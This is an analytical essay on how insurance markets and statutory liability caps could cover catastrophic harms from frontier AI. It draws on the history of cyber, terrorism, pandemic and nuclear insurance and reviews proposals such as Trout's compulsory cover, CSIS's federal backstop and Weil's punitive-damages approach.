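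Insurers have sold cover for new dangers before. Trout looks at their record with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He argues that they do reasonably well with dangers they recognise, even when the probabilities are uncertain, but fail badly with dangers they have not thought of.

His main evidence from cyber insurance is its loss ratio. He takes a ratio above 90 percent as a sign that insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims. In 2017, two global attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. The loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was still only 32.4 percent, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable through 2019. Among the insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, only about 5 percent had ratios above 100 percent between 2015 and 2017. Their ratios rarely exceeded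 130 percent and usually recovered within a year or two.

Cyber insurers' low loss ratio in 2017 doesn't show that they had priced NotPetya correctly. It stayed low partly because property insurers, whose policies didn't mention cyberattacks, paid for much of the damage. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who fought the claim for years before settling. The episode does fit Trout's claim about dangers that nobody had considered. Most AI cover also comes from policies that don't mention AI, so property insurers' experience in 2017 may be a better guide than cyber insurers' to what happens next.

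Low loss ratios also depend on policy limits. Suppose an attack hits 1,000 companies that each have a $5 million policy. The insurers pay at most $5 billion, whether each company loses $50 million or $500 million, so they can control their loss ratio without knowing how much each company will lose. But limits don't control how many policies pay out at once, and an attack on 10,000 companies would cost the insurers ten times as much.

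The limits could leave much of the harm from a catastrophic cyberattack uninsured. One 2023 estimate puts insured American losses at $30 billion for an attack expected once in 250 years. Another 2023 estimate puts the damage to the American economy at $1.1 trillion over five years. The two use different scenarios, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the insured share of losses, but it seems very unlikely that insurance would pay for most of the $1.1 trillion.

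Terrorism is the clearest case of an unpriced danger. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial property policies without charging separately for it. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, then pulled out, and insurers began excluding terrorism rather than setting a price for it. In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer the cover again and promised that the government would pay a large share of very large losses.

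Insurers had more warning about pandemics. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, the American industry introduced a standard virus exclusion for commercial property policies in 2006. When Covid-19 closed businesses in 2020, most American courts sided with insurers, either because the policy excluded viruses or because the closure had not physically damaged the property. Some British policies had broader wording, and many insurers had to pay claims after a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2021.

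These cases support Trout's distinction but make its favourable side less reassuring. Insurers who recognise a danger often refuse to cover it, and sell cover only later or with government help. The AI exclusions of 2026 follow this pattern. CSIS notes that the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature.

### What cyber insurance implies for AI

In August 2025 the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff published a more pessimistic paper about AI insurance. As Trout describes it, they use the record of cyber insurers to argue that insurers will find it very hard to compare the risks of different AI companies. Insurers would have to base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as the size of a company's operations and the industries that use its products. A developer that spent heavily on safety would then pay about the same as a careless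 one of the same size, so insurance would do little to make AI safer.

CSIS similarly says that cyber insurers learned to price risk but never built the means to verify their customers' precautions, which would have let them reduce that risk.

Trout accepts that the problem is serious but says insurers have other tools. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity besides a password. An AI insurer could likewise require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. LawAI, a legal research institute, says insurers can also use audits and refuse claims after reckless conduct. It also reports the sceptics' objection that companies take less care once someone else will pay.

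Trout also replies that even a crude premium makes a company pay more when it deploys more. He thinks competition pushes developers to release products too quickly and too widely, so charging by scale could reduce harm even if it didn't reward developers for being careful.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Trout's loss ratios measure whether premiums cover claims across the whole market, while Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that an insurer can price one company's risk correctly. Both could be right about cyber, because an insurer with 10,000 customers can misprice nearly all of them and still collect about the right total in premiums, as long as the overcharges and undercharges roughly cancel out.

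An insurer of frontier AI developers would have perhaps five large customers, so its pricing errors would not average out. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is therefore a bigger problem for pricing frontier AI insurance than it was for cyber insurance. An insurer that covers the thousands of businesses using AI has enough customers, but many of them rely on the same few models. CSIS warns that one model's failure could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated businesses at once, which makes AI risk more like terrorism or pandemic risk than ordinary liability risk.

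Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that insurance depends on being able to estimate probabilities at least roughly, and that for AI neither the probability nor the severity of harm is known. The nuclear pools are a counterexample for modest sums, since each member based its offer on what it could bear to lose. AI insurers could do the same without better data, but the total they offered would reveal almost nothing about how much harm an accident could do.

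## Liability limits proposed for frontier AI and the basis given for each

Several researchers want the law to cap what developers owe after an AI catastrophe, or to make developers insure against one. Without loss records to work from, they base their dollar amounts mostly on what companies and insurers can pay.

An insurance requirement alone doesn't limit what victims can claim. A developer with $2 billion of compulsory insurance could still owe $50 billion.

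### A cap above what developers can pay

In 2024 Trout proposed making frontier developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove fault, only the developer would be liable, and it would have to carry insurance. The cap would be well above the developer's "expected solvency", the amount it could probably pay by itself.

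He reasons that a company's assets already limit how much victims can collect. If the law requires a developer worth $5 billion to carry $20 billion in insurance, victims can collect four times as much as they could from the developer alone.

Trout gives a figure only for the point where a higher cap stops being useful. He thinks a cap much greater than "e.g. $200B" would probably make developers do less without making them more careful, like a driver who drives fewer miles but takes no more care on each one. He offers the $200 billion as an example and doesn't derive it.

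A cap of $200 billion or less can't be well above what the richest developers could pay. Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. For a small startup, a $1 billion cap might be well above what it could pay. Giving each company its own cap would solve this, but then the victims of a startup's model could collect much less than the victims of a Google model that did the same harm.

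### Two billion dollars of compulsory insurance

Trout originally thought developers needed insurance mainly because they couldn't pay large claims. By December 2025, after looking at their finances, he had concluded that the biggest companies could easily survive a $20 billion judgment, and that competition and overconfidence did more to make developers careless.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests requiring a few frontier developers to each carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure and attacks with biological weapons. The requirement is meant to create an insurer that would study and restrain the industry. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because it would do little to restrain its owner.

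The $2 billion isn't based on an estimate of losses. It is well above the roughly $500 million at which Trout expects insurers to stop offering cover, so developers could not just buy a policy and would have to form their own mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies cover them through a shared pool. Trout contrasts this with a requirement of about $100 million for many companies, which he thinks insurers would cover without much effort to model catastrophes.

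This is a reason to choose an amount above $500 million, but $1 billion or $5 billion might work equally well. Trout adds that a liability cap would lower premiums and do little harm if it were high enough, but he doesn't say how high.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) proposes that the government signal it won't oppose a mutual insurer formed by AI developers, and require insurance only if they fail to form one. For scale, the article cites the NotPetya cyberattack, which cost about $10 billion worldwide. A $2 billion policy would have covered a fifth of that loss. The article also cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

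### Layers of private, industry and government money

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would back reinsurance for the most extreme events. The abstract describes each layer by the kind of loss it would cover and gives no dollar amounts.

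This industry pool would pay for recurring losses, whereas reactor owners' retrospective premiums are for rare accidents. Within a few years, claims records could help set the pool's size, but they would help much less with the government's layer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also combines private, industry and government money, in a hypothetical arrangement whose proportions it describes as illustrative. CSIS describes the arrangement as about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. These amounts closely resemble the nuclear scheme's $500 million per site and $15 billion from reactor owners. CSIS says the precise figures matter less than making the industry pay before the government does. That explains the order of the layers, but does not show that an AI accident would cost about as much as the nuclear fund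 contains.

Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme, but Congress has not promised a particular sum for large reactors. An AI law that guaranteed federal money above the industry's share would therefore commit the government to more than current nuclear law does.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but wait before setting its size. The first step would be its proposed incident database, which would collect voluntary, anonymous reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones. State insurance regulators would also identify which AI losses American businesses can't insure. CSIS says that without this information, Congress would be authorising a backstop "in the dark".

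The proposal is right that Congress should know what private insurers exclude. But a database will mostly contain small losses, and a few years without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about the enormous losses the backstop is for. Trout and colleagues think waiting for losses is a mistake, because insurers might suddenly withdraw cover after a catastrophe, as they did for terrorism in 2001.

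Congress could settle some of the law's wording before it chooses an amount. CSIS says the law should specify which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and which official certifies the event. Otherwise, insurers and the government could spend years in court over whether the backstop applies.

### Limits that don't name an amount

CSIS also describes several American AI bills and laws from 2025 and 2026. By its account, none sets a dollar cap on damages. Most would instead change who wins a lawsuit.

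Under Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August 2026, a developer could have a licensed private body verify its systems. Courts would then presume that the developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the body had checked for. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed a serious risk. California's Senate Bill 813 would give certified systems a safe harbour from certain claims. Connecticut has already passed a law under which verification counts as evidence in court. CSIS supports this approach in a paper sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the approach.

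A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking safety rules. These fines would not limit what victims can claim.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting participating developers from ordinary injury lawsuits when a user misuses their model, which works like a liability cap of zero for those claims. Kierans and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from nuclear law. Because reactor operators can be liable for harm that other people cause if the plant's security was inadequate, they argue that AI companies should also remain responsible for misuse of their systems.

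Some developers already have a dollar cap in their contracts. CSIS cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which found that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to twelve months of the customer's fees. A business that pays $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000, even if an error cost it $10 million. The cap binds only customers, so it would not limit a claim by anyone else the system harmed.

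### How to choose an amount without accident probabilities

A legislature that can't estimate how likely each size of loss is could still choose a limit in several ways:

| Basis for the amount | Data it needs | Use in the nuclear scheme | Figure suggested for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What insurers will sell | Their offers | $60 million in 1957, $500 million per site today | About $500 million |
| What the industry can pay | Companies' accounts | NRC staff tested payments of up to $50 million per reactor | $20 billion, as a test of solvency |
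| Where more liability stops changing safety spending | How companies respond to liability | No sign of it | $200 billion |
| The cost of a modelled accident | A scenario and its damage | GAO's $15 billion estimate before the 1988 increase | $100 billion |
| A provisional amount with a review date | Claims and incidents since the last review | Expiry dates in the Price-Anderson Act | None |

The amount of cover insurers offer is easy to observe, but it can shrink when insurers become nervous, even if the possible harm has not changed. Catastrophe bonds could add money from other investors, who lose what they put in if a specified disaster happens. These bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues. Some people hope the price of such bonds would also reveal how likely a disaster is, but Trout and colleagues doubt this because investors know much less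 about the systems than developers do.

Company accounts can go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's did within a year of Trout's 2025 paper. NRC staff could use the same four utilities in 1976 and 1983, but a test of AI developers might need repeating every year.

The point where more liability stops changing behaviour is the hardest to find. Suppose each extra $100 million a developer spends on safety halves the chance of a catastrophe. If the developer weighs that cost against its expected liability and could pay whatever it owed, doubling the cap, say from $200 billion to $400 billion, would make one more halving worthwhile and so increase safety spending by only $100 million.

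Suppose instead that the developer must double its whole safety budget to halve the risk. Doubling the cap would then raise its safety spending by about 41 percent, however high the cap already was. Trout's $200 billion could be a sensible limit in the first case and far too low in the second. Nobody has published data that could show which case is closer to the truth.

A modelled accident gives a legislature a more concrete basis for a limit. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and triggers an economic slowdown, costing several trillion dollars in lost output. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, published by Insurance Business, rightly notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast.

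The size of a liability cap depends heavily on which damage is counted. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and destroyed property account for $56 billion. A cap of $56 billion would have covered little more than a third of the total. But courts often refuse to make a company pay for a whole economy's slowdown, so a legislature might reasonably leave most of that loss out of the cap.

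A provisional cap with a review date is easy to introduce. Congress tried something similar with the Price-Anderson Act, which it renewed in the 1960s and 1970s, keeping the $560 million total each time. A review date forces legislators to vote but doesn't make them use new evidence. To require that, they could specify in the law what would change the amount. For example, the cap could double if any AI incident leads to more than $1 billion in claims.

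### Sharing a levy among five developers

The nuclear industry's second layer reaches $15 billion because operators pay $158 million for each of 95 reactors. If five AI developers each paid $158 million, they would raise only $790 million. To reach $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion.

An equal share of $3 billion would be easy for some developers to pay and impossible for others. It is a little over 2 percent of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, but about 100 times the $30 million in annual revenue that Trout reported for the French developer Mistral in 2025. A law could instead set each developer's share by how much people use its models. The last column below is based on invented shares of total use for the five developers: 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent.

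| | 95 reactors | Five developers, equal shares | Five developers, charged by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | $158 million | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Smallest share | $158 million | $3 billion | $750 million |
| Money left if the member with the largest share can't pay | $14.9 billion | $12 billion | $9 billion |

Charging by use makes the levy more affordable, but the fund then depends on its biggest member. That developer may also be the most likely to cause an accident, because more people use its models, and the accident may bankrupt it. The reactors in the nuclear column are less independent than they look, because some companies own several. In 1998 Unicom alone owned more than a tenth of the reactors in the scheme.

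The developers might also run short of money at the same time. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could cause investors to sell AI shares and banks to restrict credit. A utility can keep selling electricity after an accident at another company's plant, unless regulators shut its own reactors too. AI developers that rely on new investment would each have to find $3 billion when investors had lost confidence in them. Spreading the payments over several years would help, although victims would have to wait or the fund would have to borrow. At the nuclear scheme's maximum yearly rate, each of the five developers would pay about $470 million a year for more than six years.

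One advantage of a small group is that each member would have a much stronger reason to insist that its rivals be careful. A reactor owner pays about 1 percent of the second layer for each reactor it has, so a utility with one reactor loses relatively little from another company's mistake. With five equal members, each developer would pay a fifth.

Trout and colleagues also mention a stricter arrangement, in which the other developers pay whatever a bankrupt one still owes. This would not require setting an amount in advance, and victims would go unpaid only if the whole industry ran out of money. But a careful developer could lose everything because of a careless rival, which might discourage new companies from entering.

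### The case against any cap

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants liability to cover risks that no company could pay for or insure. He co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which notes that scholars disagree about punitive damages, which courts award beyond a victim's loss. Some want to limit or abolish them so that insurers will cover AI more readily. Weil wants to expand them so that after a near miss, a developer pays for the catastrophe it risked.

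Suppose that one in every 1,000 accidents with an AI system causes a $1 trillion disaster, and the others cause $100 million in losses each. If the developer can pay at most $100 billion, $900 billion of the disaster's losses would go unpaid, or about $900 million for each smaller accident. Under Weil's approach, a court could order the developer to pay that $900 million as punitive damages after a smaller accident, in addition to the $100 million loss. This would give the developer a reason to prevent disasters that would otherwise cost it no more than the $100 billion it can pay. A liability cap of $500 million would halve the $1 billion it could owe after each smaller accident.

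The main difficulty is that the court needs to know how often a near miss becomes a disaster. If one in 10,000 does, the extra payment should be about $90 million, and if one in 100 does, about $9 billion. Courts would at least know more than a legislature that set a cap beforehand, because they could examine how the system had failed. But there would be no near miss to punish if the first serious accident were the disaster.

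Trout's reply to Weil, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), argues for a government insurer of last resort. The government would charge developers premiums in advance for disasters that private insurers can't cover, and could spend the money on safety. To set the premiums, it would still have to estimate the risk. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster implies a premium of $1 billion a year, while a 0.01 percent chance implies $100 million. Trout suggests that prediction markets could help with the estimates, but only after considerable work.

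A more basic objection is that a legislature can't know how much loss a cap would leave victims to bear unless it knows how large accidents could be.

Defenders of a cap reply that victims may lose very little, because even under unlimited liability a company can pay only what it has. How much victims lose therefore depends on the company's wealth. Suppose an accident causes $100 billion in damage and liability is capped at $20 billion, with insurance covering the full $20 billion. If the developer had only $1 billion and no other insurance, victims would collect $1 billion under unlimited liability and $20 billion under the capped scheme. If it could pay $130 billion, unlimited liability would cover all their losses, and the cap would cost them $80 billion. The defenders' argument was stronger when the leading startups had much less money.

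Victims would do even better if the law required $20 billion of insurance and didn't cap liability, because they could collect from the insurer and then from the developer. Japan and Switzerland do this for nuclear power, with smaller amounts. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, but a $20 billion policy already limits the insurer's losses from claims to $20 billion. A legal cap makes insurance much cheaper only if the law would otherwise make developers insure a larger sum. It mainly protects developers from having to pay claims above the policy limit with their own money.

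In 1957 Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents to get companies to build reactors. The argument is weaker for AI, because developers have built frontier models without a cap, and Trout and colleagues cite projections that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Kierans and colleagues suggest giving developers a cap only if they accept strict safety standards and outside certification. The public would then get these safeguards in return for bearing losses above the cap, but a developer would agree only if the cap was worth more to it than the cost of meeting the standards.
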